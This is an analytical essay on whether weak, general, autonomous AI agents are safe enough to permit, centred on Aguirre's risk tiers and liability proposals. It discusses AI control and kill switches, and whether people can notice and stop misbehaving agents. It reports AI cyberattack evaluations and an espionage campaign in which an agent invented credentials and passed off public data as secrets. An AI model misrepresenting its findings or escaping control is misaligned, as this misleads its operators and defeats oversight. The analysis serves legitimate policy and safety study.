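# Are general, autonomous AI agents safe enough to permit if they stay below human expert level?

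## What would a rule that permits weak general agents allow, and why might weakness make them safe?

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal over many steps by taking actions with tools, without a person approving each step. A system that compares fares, books a flight, pays for it and enters it in the calendar is an agent, but a chatbot that only suggests an itinerary is not. Some proposals for regulating AI would ban or tightly restrict autonomous, general agents that are as skilled as human experts, but treat less skilled ones more leniently. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who directs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of AI and other powerful technologies, makes one such proposal in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He argues that governments should prevent the development of general, autonomous AI at or above the level of top experts and encourage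 more limited systems instead. Treating weaker agents more leniently makes sense only if their weakness makes them much safer.

### Models, agents and copies

Almost all current AI rests on neural networks, mathematical structures whose behaviour depends on numbers called weights. Large models have billions or trillions of them. A training procedure sets the weights by adjusting them repeatedly to improve the network's score at some task, such as predicting the next word in a text. The resulting set of weights is the model, and whoever holds it can run and modify it. OpenAI trained GPT-4, its 2023 language model, to generate text, and the model turned out to have many abilities that its developers had neither intended nor predicted. Aguirre concludes that the range of things a general model can do is uncertain, which is a problem for any rule that sorts models by what they can do.

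A language model by itself only produces text. A scaffold turns it into an agent. This is software that gives the model tools and memory and runs it in a loop. The scaffold sends the model a goal, a description of the tools and a record of what has happened so far. The model writes the next step, such as a web search or a payment. The scaffold carries out that step, adds the result to the record and sends everything back to the model. The loop continues until the model outputs a final result or reaches a limit on time or money. The same model weights can therefore be used in a passive chatbot and in an agent with access to a bank account.

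An operator can run as many copies, or instances, of a model at once as the hardware allows. Aguirre lists some advantages that AI systems would have over human workers: they do not tire, run faster on more computing power, communicate at machine speed, and can be copied along with any expertise they have acquired. He is describing expert-level systems, but none of these advantages requires expertise.

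Long tasks are a separate difficulty. Aguirre points out that if a task has twenty steps and every step has to go right, whoever does it needs to be about 97 per cent reliable at each step to succeed half the time. Researchers measure how long a task an agent can complete by its time horizon, which is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by the time a skilled person would need. A model with a one-hour horizon at 50 per cent completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. Its horizon at 80 per cent is shorter. So an agent can answer examination questions better than a specialist and still fail to complete a day of the specialist's work.

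### Three properties and a safe harbour

Aguirre finds the phrase "human-level AI" unhelpful because people differ enormously in skill, and AI systems are far above people in some respects and well below them in others. He instead sorts systems by their autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope and adaptability), and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is better than any person at that task but is neither general nor autonomous. In March 2025, Aguirre wrote that only humans combined all three properties to a high degree, and he expected the most acute risks to come from AI systems that also did so.

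Aguirre's quickest remedy is liability, because legislatures can clarify it before any agency has written detailed standards. Under ordinary fault-based law, a person harmed by a product generally has to show that someone was at fault. Aguirre would make the developers and operators of highly autonomous, general and capable systems strictly liable, so they would answer for harm even if they had not been careless, as people who keep wild animals or transport explosives already do. The liability would also be joint and several, so all the firms responsible for the product would owe the damages and have to divide them among themselves. Executives and board members would face personal liability for gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

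A safe harbour returns a developer from this regime to fault-based liability. A developer can claim one for a system that is weak, narrow or passive, that used little computation, or that has strong enough guarantees of safety and control. Aguirre's example of a weak system that is general and autonomous is "a capable and trustworthy but limited personal assistant". Unless the claim relies on low computation, the developer must prepare a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is acceptably safe, and an agency or accredited auditor must approve it.

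Aguirre was more guarded about the assistant when interviewed for Clearer Thinking's podcast episode *AI* (2025). He said that a system that is quite autonomous but not very smart or not very general "could be fine too", though his example was the self-driving car. He also described the personal assistant as general but not super autonomous, perhaps "a little bit autonomous". The assistant in the essay is fully autonomous, which makes it the harder case.

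The safe harbour would also leave weaker agents under fault-based liability. Aguirre argues that this kind of liability is inadequate for advanced AI because fault is hard to trace in systems that nobody fully understands and that many parties help to build. Fault is not much easier to trace when the system is less skilled. A weak agent can still combine one firm's model, another firm's scaffold and a customer's permissions, and courts would still have to decide which party was at fault.

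### What the permitted tier requires

Liability in this plan is partly a stopgap until regulation arrives, when the safe harbours become lighter regulatory regimes. Aguirre sets these out as risk tiers, RT-0 to RT-4, based mostly on how many of the three properties a system has in strong form. A month before the essay, the Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) presented the same tiers with somewhat different conditions.

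| Tier | Strong in | Before training | Before deployment, Aguirre | Before deployment, Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | None of the three | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | One | Nothing | Depends on risk and use, possibly a safety case | Safety audits by national authorities |
| RT-2 | Two | Registration with a national authority | Safety case that bounds the risk of major harm, plus independent audits | Company assessment that bounds the risk of major harm in numbers |
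| RT-3 | All three | Advance approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case that guarantees bounded risk, plus controllability, a kill switch that nobody can remove and other specifications | Formal verification of similar specifications |
| RT-4 | Any system above the computation caps | Prohibited | Prohibited | Prohibited |

An agent that is general and autonomous but weak falls in RT-2 because it is strong in two properties, generality and autonomy, so it is permitted only under conditions. The developer must register the system, argue with evidence that the risk of major harm stays below an authorised level, let independent auditors attack the system both from outside and with access to its internals, and get approval from the authorities wherever people can use it. Systems with two of the properties carry higher risk and "will require major efforts to manage", according to *Engineering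 the future*, a chapter in the web edition of the essay Keep The Future Human. The chapter also calls for guarantees that limit what autonomous systems can do, each giving the probability of something happening and a reason to believe that figure. The Future of Life Institute compares this with nuclear power. By its account, American plants may operate only if government-appointed experts approve a study that puts the yearly risk of meltdown below one in a million.

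That is a demanding requirement for a personal assistant, and probably no one could produce such a number for an agent that runs on a language model. Aguirre looks to mathematical proof for guarantees this strong, but he said in 2025 that such proofs worked only for quite short programs and simple properties.

More importantly, the tiers don't name a kill switch or explicitly require controllability and cybersecurity until RT-3. A careful assessor might ask for these in an RT-2 safety case, but the tier's wording doesn't require it. Yet the obvious reason for tolerating weak agents is that people can switch them off. Aguirre does close one gap by allowing no exemption for models with published weights. Assessors should assume that users of a widely available model will remove any safeguard they can.

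A system can also change tier while its weights stay the same. The Future of Life Institute puts OpenAI's reasoning model o3 in Tier 2, as general and intelligent but not autonomous. By the same criteria, o3 would belong in Tier 3 if it were put in a scaffold that let it carry out long tasks unsupervised. GPT-4 would move from Tier 1 to Tier 2 in the same way. Aguirre tries to account for this by defining strong autonomy to include any system that "can easily be made to perform" many-step tasks without much oversight, whereas the institute counts only what a system can already do. But Aguirre still lists GPT-4 as not strongly autonomous, while noting elsewhere in the essay that developers can use wrappers to turn language models into agents. Aguirre doesn't specify how much effort still counts as "easily."

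### Two definitions of "weak"

What the rule allows depends on the meaning of "weak", which Aguirre defines in two ways. In his appendix on liability (Appendix C), an AI system is weak if it is, roughly, below human expert level at the tasks its developer intends it for. In his appendix on the risk tiers (Appendix D), a system is weak in intelligence unless it matches human experts at the tasks it does best and, if it is a general model, does so across a broad range of tasks.

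Suppose a company sells an office assistant that manages calendars, mail and travel. A good human secretary is clearly better at all of this, because the agent double-books people, misreads the tone of messages and forgets which people can't be seated together. However, the model inside it writes software, solves mathematical problems and answers questions in chemistry and law as well as specialists do. Under Appendix C the assistant is weak, so its maker can claim the safe harbour of fault-based liability. But under Appendix D it is strong in intelligence, and since it is also general and autonomous, it belongs in RT-3, the strictest tier short of prohibition, which requires approval before training and a kill switch.

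The case is plausible. Aguirre complained to Clearer Thinking that anyone who just wants an assistant to manage a calendar has to take the expertise of a nuclear physicist, a virologist and a prize-winning mathematician "along for the ride".

The reverse mismatch can also occur, when an agent is expert at the one job its maker sells it for and mediocre at everything else. Such an agent is strong under Appendix C and weak under Appendix D. Putting it in the lower tier matters little if the job is proofreading, but looks plainly wrong if the job is virology. Aguirre more or less concedes this when he says that an expert virology system should probably go in a higher tier even if it is narrow and passive.

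Appendix D is the better guide for judging safety. A developer decides what a product is for, but an agent that goes wrong, or that someone misuses, can act outside that purpose. The sense of "weak" that matters most is therefore "short of expert level across a broad range of tasks", though unusually strong individual skills also need attention.

Aguirre's examples show roughly where he draws the line. He lists GPT-4 as not strong in intelligence and o3 as strong. He places o1, OpenAI's earlier reasoning model, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 between them as "human-competitive", meaning about average human level and sometimes better. The boundary is blurry, because o1 counts as only human-competitive even though it scored above the expert average on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science questions. Human experts average 70 per cent on that test, and Aguirre reports 56 per cent for GPT-4o (a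 later version of GPT-4), 78 for o1 and 88 for o3. He leaves it to company consortia, working with civil-society groups and government agencies, to define the terms.

The agents at issue, then, are something like GPT-4, or at most o1, in a competent scaffold. The leading systems of 2026 are well past o3, so they are not weak by this measure, and incidents involving them are only indirect evidence about weak agents. Systems as capable as GPT-4 have also come to need less computation than the original, probably by a factor of ten, according to Aguirre in an interview about the essay on the Future of Life Institute Podcast.

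### The overpowering argument

One reason to tolerate a general, autonomous agent that lacks expert skill is that people ought to be able to control a system less capable than they are. This reverses Aguirre's case against superintelligence, his term for AI beyond the level of top experts. He argues that control fails when a system is too far ahead of the people in charge of it in speed, complexity and depth, and he compares a person commanding a superintelligence to a fern controlling General Motors. He partly accepts the reverse argument himself. In a note to his essay, he grants that the risk from a rogue AI could in principle be relatively minor if people can still shut the system down, and he allows that even expert-level agents might be manageable, because capable people more or less are.

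This reasoning does not require the agent to have good aims. Aguirre separates being under control from being aligned, that is, from wanting what the people in charge want: employees may disagree with their chief executive about everything and still follow orders. The case for weak agents is a case about control. Call it the overpowering argument. It has four premises:

1. People notice when an agent misbehaves.
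2. They act in time, before the misbehaviour does serious harm.
3. They have the means to stop the agent, wherever it is running.
4. The agent stays weak.

If all four hold, a weak agent can cause trouble but cannot overpower anyone, and the trouble ends when people decide to end it.

The claim that people notice has some merit, since a clumsy agent should be easier to catch. Aguirre described the language models of early 2025 as being in something of a sweet spot, smart enough to understand what people want but not smart enough to plan elaborate deceptions. But somebody has to be looking, and Aguirre's remarks in the Clearer Thinking interview weaken the case for his own safe harbour. He said that an autonomous system can run at fifty times human speed, that an operator can run fifty of them in parallel, and that a person can't keep up in either case. Both problems come from autonomy and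 would arise even with quite unskilled agents. "Can people notice and stop weak agents in time?" tests the premise that people notice. "Can many cheap copies make up for missing skill?" and "Can a group of weak agents do what an expert can?" cover whether numbers cancel the advantage that people have over a single weak agent.

Whether people stop a weak agent in time depends on how fast the harm happens as well as how fast they act. The premise also tacitly assumes that any harm the agent does before someone stops it will be bearable. That would follow if only experts could cause a catastrophe, but if a mediocre agent can cause one, stopping it an hour later may be too late. We therefore first need to know whether catastrophic harm requires expert skill.

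Aguirre told the Future of Life Institute Podcast that developers have to build in the means of stopping an agent beforehand, because they cannot count on finding one in an emergency. He favours chips that must keep asking for permission to run and that stop when permission lapses. But he wants this for very powerful systems, and says that nobody would want it for everyday use, where a product that stops when it loses its connection is a nuisance. Weak agents are everyday products. For them, the premise that people can stop an agent rests on simpler measures, such as revoking passwords, closing accounts and shutting down servers, which work as long as someone responsible controls the machines. The section "Can weak agents spread and persist outside anyone's control?" covers cases where nobody responsible does.

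Aguirre himself doubts that agents will stay weak. He expects competition among developers, competition among users and AI's contribution to its own improvement to carry systems past human level, and he warns that pushing hard on any one of the three properties tends to raise the others. An agent can also become more capable in more ordinary ways, such as when a customer attaches a better scaffold to it the day after its audit. The sections "Does a deployed agent stay at the level at which it was assessed?" and "Can a ceiling on capability be checked and kept?" examine whether agents will stay weak. "What do systems built for weak agents hand to stronger ones?" covers a related problem, which is that even an agent that never improves may have a successor that takes over its passwords.

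## Does catastrophic harm require expert skill?

The answer depends on how much harm counts as a catastrophe and on what has kept such harm rare so far.

### How much harm counts as catastrophic

California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in September 2025, covers the largest AI models and sets a legal threshold for catastrophic risk. The text archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The casualty threshold is a political choice. An earlier draft set it at more than 100 people, according to a California Assembly committee's analysis.

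Other definitions set a much higher threshold. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, reserve the word for harms that affect about 10 per cent of the world's population. Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) defines "civilizational devastation" as the death of at least 15 per cent of humanity or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Fifteen per cent of humanity is now more than a billion people, over twenty million times California's threshold. The lower threshold suits a rule about personal assistants better, because any regulator would call such a product unsafe long before it had killed a billion people. This report therefore uses "catastrophic" in California's sense below, and "devastation" in Bostrom's.

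The California law covers a model's help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon only if that help is "expert-level". It also covers a model that commits a cyberattack, theft or assault without meaningful human oversight, or that evades the control of its developer or user, whatever the model's level of skill. The law applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, so an agent built on something like GPT-4 would probably fall outside it. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that models behind the frontier may also come to pose significant catastrophic risk, and that they may then need separate legislation.

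### What holds harm back

Anyone who wants to do great harm needs skill, enough attempts, access to the target or the materials, money, and the willingness to go through with it. Most harms stay rare because one of these is scarce.

| What is scarce | A harm that this holds back | What a limit on the agent's skill does |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Making a dangerous virus from scratch | Protects, unless someone else supplies the skill |
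| Attempts | Fraud that fools one recipient in ten thousand | Protects little, since the agent only has to succeed occasionally |
| Access | Shutting down a power plant from its control room | Does nothing once the agent has the access, and makes accidents likelier |
| Money | Producing the material for an atomic bomb | Adds little, since the expensive equipment is still missing |
| Willingness | Driving a lorry into a crowd | Does nothing |

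Keeping an AI agent below expert level protects people only where causing harm requires expert skill. An agent that already has the passwords to a system can misuse it without knowing how to steal them, just as a bank clerk who has the combination can empty the vault without knowing how to crack a safe.

The five items can also partly substitute for one another. Someone with money can hire experts, and many attempts can make up for a low chance of success on each, which the next section works out. A skilled person can also build a tool that unskilled people then use. This is a problem for a rule based on an agent's own skill, because the agent can draw on the skill in published software, in other services or of the person directing it. Testing the agent alone will miss some of this.

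### What amateurs have done with software

A computer worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to another, is a useful limiting case because it has no general competence.

Robert Tappan Morris released a famous computer worm in November 1988. He was in the first year of a computer science doctorate at Cornell, according to eWeek's *Who Let The Worms Out?*. The internet then connected a little over 60,000 computers, many at universities and government laboratories. GAO's *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, puts the first sightings at 9 p.m. on 2 November. By early the next morning, the worm had reached thousands of machines and slowed them badly. University experts removed it from most sites in about two days.

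Nobody knows exactly how much damage the Morris worm did. The usual figure of 6,000 infected computers comes from a guess that it had reached a tenth of the machines at MIT, which somebody extrapolated to the whole network. A Harvard researcher who questioned users thought 1,000 to 3,000 was closer, and estimated the losses at between $100,000 and $10 million. NASA's Ames Research Center put its loss at $72,500 and the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory at $100,000, mostly in staff time. The damage was limited because Morris had not written the worm to destroy anything. It destroyed no files, but computer experts told GAO that a few changes to the program would have let it erase them, or alter them unnoticed for weeks.

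It is debatable whether Morris counts as a non-expert, and he is better described as a gifted student than as an amateur. *The internet worm*, a paper in NASA's technical archive, attributes the attacks in the program's code to "a knowledgeable insider". Stuart McClure, a security specialist who took the worm apart while he was a teaching assistant, recalled in Dark Reading's *25 Years After* finding it "way too easy" to carry out. Both may be right, since Morris evidently knew the systems well but the openings he used took little skill to exploit.

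The ILOVEYOU worm of May 2000 is a clearer case. Its author, Onel de Guzman, was a young man who had studied computing in Manila. The worm infected only Windows computers and spread by mailing itself to everyone in the address book of each person who opened it, as GAO's *Information Security* describes. It relied on people's curiosity about a message from someone they knew. Commonly quoted but rough estimates put its cost in the billions of dollars, largely for lost work and cleanup.

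In 2016, three American men of about college age wrote Mirai, malware that took over large numbers of poorly protected cameras and routers and used them to flood websites with traffic. One of them published the code. That October, other people used it to make Twitter, Netflix and many other services unreachable for much of a day, and they did not need the skill it had taken to write it. Lapsus$, a loose group with several teenage members, relied more on the access it obtained than on technical brilliance when it broke into Microsoft, Nvidia and the login company Okta in early 2022 and stole data and source code.

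None of the four cases was clearly a catastrophe. Even the Harvard researcher's highest estimate for the Morris worm is a hundredth of the Californian threshold. Mirai and Lapsus$ caused outages and thefts, but no known deaths and no property destruction near that scale. ILOVEYOU is borderline. Its barely skilled author exceeded the threshold if the estimates in the billions are roughly right and lost working hours count, but the law counts damage to property, and lost working hours are hard to classify that way.

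This record is still less reassuring than it looks. The worms needed almost no skill to spread as widely as they did, and the damage stayed modest partly because their creators didn't want more. Equally widespread worms designed to be more destructive might have done more harm.

### A group that had nearly everything but skill

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect, was rich, had trained chemists and doctors among its members, and was willing to kill strangers in large numbers. Bostrom names it, along with Al-Qaeda, as a group that sought nuclear and biological weapons and would probably have used them.

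Aum's attempts at biological weapons caused no known mass casualties. Its nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed more than a dozen people and injured thousands. The attack probably meets California's definition of a catastrophe because of the injuries, but it killed far fewer people than the sect intended. Its chemists could make a nerve agent, but they could not produce and spread it well enough to kill on that scale.

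This case is the best historical support for a ceiling on skill. A group with money, time and the will to kill fell short mainly because it could not make its weapons work. But this is only one group's experience in the early 1990s, and such weapons may not stay as hard to make as they were then.

### If destruction became easy

In his essay, Bostrom imagines that the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had found that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Governments might try to keep this secret, but other physicists would rediscover it, and a ban on the materials would be hard to enforce because glass is everywhere. In Bostrom's more optimistic version, many cities are destroyed and the survivors live under constant surveillance. He considers it lucky that a real bomb needs several kilograms of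 plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce.

Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). His vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn holds at least one black ball, a technology that makes devastation extremely likely by default. "By default" means in a world like the present one, where states cannot reliably stop individuals before they act, no authority can reliably solve global problems, and people's motives vary widely. A small fraction of people, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them. If only one person in ten million would blow up a city given an easy way to do it, a world of eight billion would hold 800 such people.

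The skill needed to cause a catastrophe depends on how destructive each success is. Bostrom describes a world where five semi-skilled people need a year to build one bulky nuclear device of a few kilotons, and he thinks most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could instead use that year to produce a disease that kills billions from a single release, he expects civilization to be destroyed within a few years. The team is equally skilled in both cases, so a ceiling set at "semi-skilled" would be adequate in the first but useless in the second. An assessor cannot choose a safe ceiling by looking at the agent alone, since the next discovery may lower the skill that destruction requires.

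Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, and says only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

One objection is that Bostrom's cases are hypothetical. No one has yet discovered a "black ball" technology, and the real ways to cause mass death require scarce materials and practical skill as well as knowledge. The hypothesis is also a poor argument against weak agents in particular, because if nuclear weapons were easy to make, people could destroy cities without any AI. Weak agents might still increase the number of attackers, either by helping more people act on a destructive wish or by acting on one themselves. I think the objection makes it less likely that a weak agent would find an easy way to cause mass death, but doesn't rule it out.

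### Whether AI makes up for missing skill in biology

Grey and Segerie argue that AI is removing old bottlenecks, so one motivated person with AI assistance could do what used to take a team of experts and a lot of money. If they are right, the difficulty Aum had would disappear.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this claim in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the internet and 77 to use language models as well. The tasks followed the steps a laboratory takes to build a virus from a known genetic sequence, but used a harmless virus. The core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Participants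 got a fully equipped laboratory and safety training, but no instruction in the biology.

Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6 per cent). This difference could easily be due to chance. The models helped most with growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded with them and 55.3 per cent without, but even this gap narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource.

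The low numbers also make the trial's results hard to interpret. Its designers had expected 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the group with language models to finish. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The researchers therefore pooled all the tasks after the fact in a statistical model, and estimated that language models raised success on a typical task about 1.4-fold. The 95 per cent credible interval, which has a 95 per cent probability of containing the true value under the statistical model, ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so language models could have reduced success or more than doubled it. For the core sequence alone, the upper end was 2.35, which would raise the internet group's completion rate of 6.6 per cent, or one novice in fifteen, to about one in six or seven. The group with language models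 also got further on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked.

The participants could use the leading models of mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3 and, from August, GPT-5, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Aguirre counts o3 as strong in intelligence, and Hong and colleagues report that the leading models outperform experts on written biology tests. In the laboratory, however, the models often gave wrong answers about which DNA fragments and reagents to use, and novices could not tell. Expert-level written knowledge therefore did little to replace practical skill, and a weaker model would presumably have done less. This is somewhat indirect support for a skill ceiling, because it suggests that the barrier in biology is still high for both novices and models.

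The trial is limited evidence, because stronger models have come out since and it tested novices who chose what to ask a chatbot. It did not test an autonomous agent directing a trained technician or an automated laboratory. On the other hand, the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials and set the steps as separate tasks, whereas someone making a real attempt would also need money and access. Perhaps the most worrying result is that five people in the internet group completed the sequence in eight weeks without relevant training or AI.

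### Attacks on computer networks

A software attack requires no physical work, so an AI agent can carry one out from beginning to end. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, reports how agents did on a simulated attack against a company network. The attack has 32 steps, from first exploration to complete takeover, and the institute estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, averaged 22 and was the first model to finish, in three of its ten attempts. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) gives the institute's figures for a newer version a month later. The newer version finished the same attack in six of ten attempts and solved a second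 simulation, of an industrial control system, in three of ten.

Both are frontier models and neither is weak in general, though Opus 4.6 fell short of expert level on this task, since it completed only half of the attack on average. GPT-4o, which the institute also tested, is a better guide to the agents that a lenient rule would permit. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* notes that older models like GPT-4o level off early as the computing budget grows, while the newest keep improving steeply. The comparison is not quite even, because the institute gave GPT-4o at most 10 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) and Mythos Preview up to 100 million. But it fits the view that a weak agent fails at a long attack, in which each step depends on the one before, even when it has plenty of time.

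The simulated network was easier to attack than many real ones. The institute gave the models access to it, much as the biology trial supplied a laboratory. Nobody was defending the network, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended companies once it has access, but says it cannot tell how the model would do against well-defended ones.

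### When experts direct the agent

A ceiling on an agent's skill does not limit the skill of the people who use it. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes with high confidence to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about thirty targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It succeeded in a small number of cases.

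Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. People also chose the targets and built the system the agent ran in. The agent sometimes invented login details or presented public information as a secret it had found, which a competent spy would not do. The figures are Anthropic's own, about the misuse of its own product, and PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* reported that security specialists were sceptical.

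If the account is broadly right, the attackers had enough skill but lacked labour, and the agent supplied a great deal of it at a speed no human team could match. The agent was useful despite its mistakes because people checked its results at key points. A state agency could use a weaker agent in the same way for simpler parts of the work, although it would have to check more and would probably gain less. Anthropic also says that less experienced groups can now potentially carry out such attacks, but its case is weak evidence for that because the group it describes was neither inexperienced nor poor. The attack was also not a catastrophe by the Californian threshold, since Anthropic reports stolen data but no deaths or property damage.

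### What a ceiling on skill would prevent

A ceiling would help most against biological and chemical weapons and long intrusions into defended networks. Aum's failure, the biology trial and GPT-4o's results all suggest that the skills needed for these attacks are still scarce. However, the ceiling has to apply to those particular skills, because limiting an assistant's performance at office work would not reduce its model's knowledge of virology.

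A ceiling below expert level would do much less against harm that comes from repetition, such as fraud or attacks on poorly maintained computers. Each success is small and takes little skill. The total harm may exceed a billion dollars without any single incident reaching California's threshold, so it might never count as catastrophic under the law. A ceiling would also do little about experts who want cheap labour, or about destructive tools that somebody else has already built.

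Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, give some support to both sides. They point out that a system is easier to show safe when its capabilities are limited, and they expect people to struggle to intervene if AI systems pursue harmful strategies "with sufficient skill". But they also cite computer worms, which have almost no skill, as evidence that controlling software is an old and unsolved problem.

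Access is the most serious gap in the protection that limiting an agent's skill provides. A weak agent cannot break into a chemical plant's control system, but the plant's owner can give it the password. Its weakness then becomes a danger, because an agent that forgets instructions and misreads messages is more likely than an expert to open the wrong valve. Such an accident could injure more than 50 people.

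## Can many cheap copies make up for missing skill?

An agent that fails nine times out of ten poses little threat on its own, but an operator who runs a hundred copies may need only one to succeed. How far copies can replace skill depends on how many an operator can run and afford, and whether they all fail for the same reasons.

### How many copies the proposed cap allows

Aguirre proposes capping the speed of any one AI system at 10^20 operations a second. He estimates that a model needs roughly 10^15 to 10^16 operations a second to process text as fast as a person, so a system at the cap could run 10,000 to 100,000 copies at that speed.

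The true number is probably much higher, because Aguirre's estimate seems to overstate the computation GPT-4 needs. It assumes 560 trillion operations for each token GPT-4 writes, at seven tokens a second. But according to *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, a model performs about two operations per token for each weight it uses, plus some extra to keep track of earlier text. At that rate, 560 trillion operations would imply about 280 trillion weights in use, whereas Aguirre himself says the largest models have trillions in total. The figure would make sense if it were 560 billion. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (October 2025) puts the newer GPT-5 at 100 to 600 billion operations per token, which supports the lower figure.

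At 560 billion operations per token, a copy of GPT-4 running at human speed needs about 4 × 10^12 operations a second, so 25 million copies fit under the cap. Chips run well below their maximum speed when they serve a model. Epoch AI assumes 5 to 30 per cent of that maximum, which would leave room for about 1.3 to 7.7 million copies if regulators counted the chips' full speed against the cap. Limiting a system to 100,000 copies would require a cap at least ten times lower.

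A copy that writes at human speed may still take longer than a person to finish a task. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 uses 100,000 to a million tokens on a software task that takes a person an hour. At seven tokens a second, a copy would need about 4 to 40 hours to write that many. In a more extreme case, Aguirre estimates that OpenAI's o3 would need about 10^20 operations a second to solve hard visual puzzles as fast as a competent person. One such copy would use the whole cap, though his estimate may contain the same error as the one for GPT-4.

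The cap also applies to each system separately. Under Aguirre's Appendix A, a system's total includes every calculation that could have changed a given output, including the model's training and any other AI output that went into it. The system's speed is how much this total grows from one output to the next, divided by the time between them. If a firm runs a million copies of an assistant for a million customers, and no copy reads another's output, their calculations can't affect each other's outputs, so each copy has its own total and stays far below the cap. If a thousand copies passed drafts to one another, their calculations would be counted together.

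This has odd consequences for repeated attempts. A thousand attempts count as one system if a program compares them and picks the best, because each could have affected the result. They might not count as one system if a person picks, because Aguirre excludes trial models that people discard on their own judgement and stops the count wherever a person has significantly changed the input. Copies that each try a different target need no comparison, so they may also count separately. The boundary is unclear on the open internet, where one copy may read a page that another has edited. Aguirre wants a clear reason to believe that two computations are independent before they are counted separately, but a regulator could hardly trace every such link.

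Aguirre designed his cap on connected computation to guard against superintelligence, and it makes sense for that purpose, but neither the cap nor his safe harbour for low computation limits the number of separate weak agents. He would set the safe harbour's thresholds at least ten times below the caps, which means at most 10^26 operations for training and 10^19 operations per second for running. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train and could qualify, and even by Aguirre's estimate the running limit allows 1,000 to 10,000 connected copies.

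The supply of chips is a firmer limit. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's newest generation of chips, which made up about 40 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, could generate between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second running a leading open model. That is enough for roughly 70 million to 3 billion copies working at a human speed of seven tokens a second. For agents, the number is near the lower end because they have to reread long records. The capacity grows about 3.4-fold a year, but Epoch AI finds signs that demand grows about tenfold, so anyone who wants to run a very large number of copies will have to outbid other customers.

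### What a copy costs

At late-2026 prices, an ordinary person can afford to run a few thousand copies. On 10 November, OpenAI's small model GPT-6 Luna cost $0.10 per million tokens read and $0.50 per million written, the lowest prices in a comparison by the Lebanese news site Libnanews (*Costs of AI*, 2026). The previous version, GPT-5.6 Luna, started at $1 and $6 in June, and OpenAI cut its price by 80 per cent on 30 July (Woolf, *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, 2026).

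A copy that writes seven tokens a second writes about 25,000 an hour, which costs just over a cent at the November price. Reading costs more, because an agent rereads its record at every step. If agents read 25 to 128 tokens for each one they write, the range Epoch AI uses, each copy costs 8 to 34 cents an hour in total, and ten thousand copies cost $800 to $3,400. The real bill may be smaller, since providers charge less for text the model has already processed. For GPT-5.6 Luna, that discount was 90 per cent.

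GPT-6 Luna is probably more capable than GPT-4, so a truly weak agent may cost even less. A model that matched GPT-3.5, GPT-4's predecessor, on a broad test of knowledge cost $20 per million tokens in November 2022 and 7 cents in October 2024, according to Stanford's AI Index, as cited by Libnanews. At the other end of the November list, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cost $8 and $40, so one copy cost as much as 80 copies of GPT-6 Luna.

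Companies that sell access to a model can also limit the number of copies directly. In May 2026, DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, listed a limit of 2,500 simultaneous requests for its V4 Flash model. Someone who runs published weights on their own machines is not bound by this kind of limit.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose a task has n steps that must all go right, and an agent gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. It completes the task with probability p^n. For 20 steps at 90 per cent each, this is 0.9^20, or about 12 per cent.

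If k copies try independently, at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p^n)^k. For the same task, at least one of six copies succeeds 54 per cent of the time, which matches a single agent that is 97 per cent reliable at each step. With a hundred copies, the chance that all of them fail is about two in a million.

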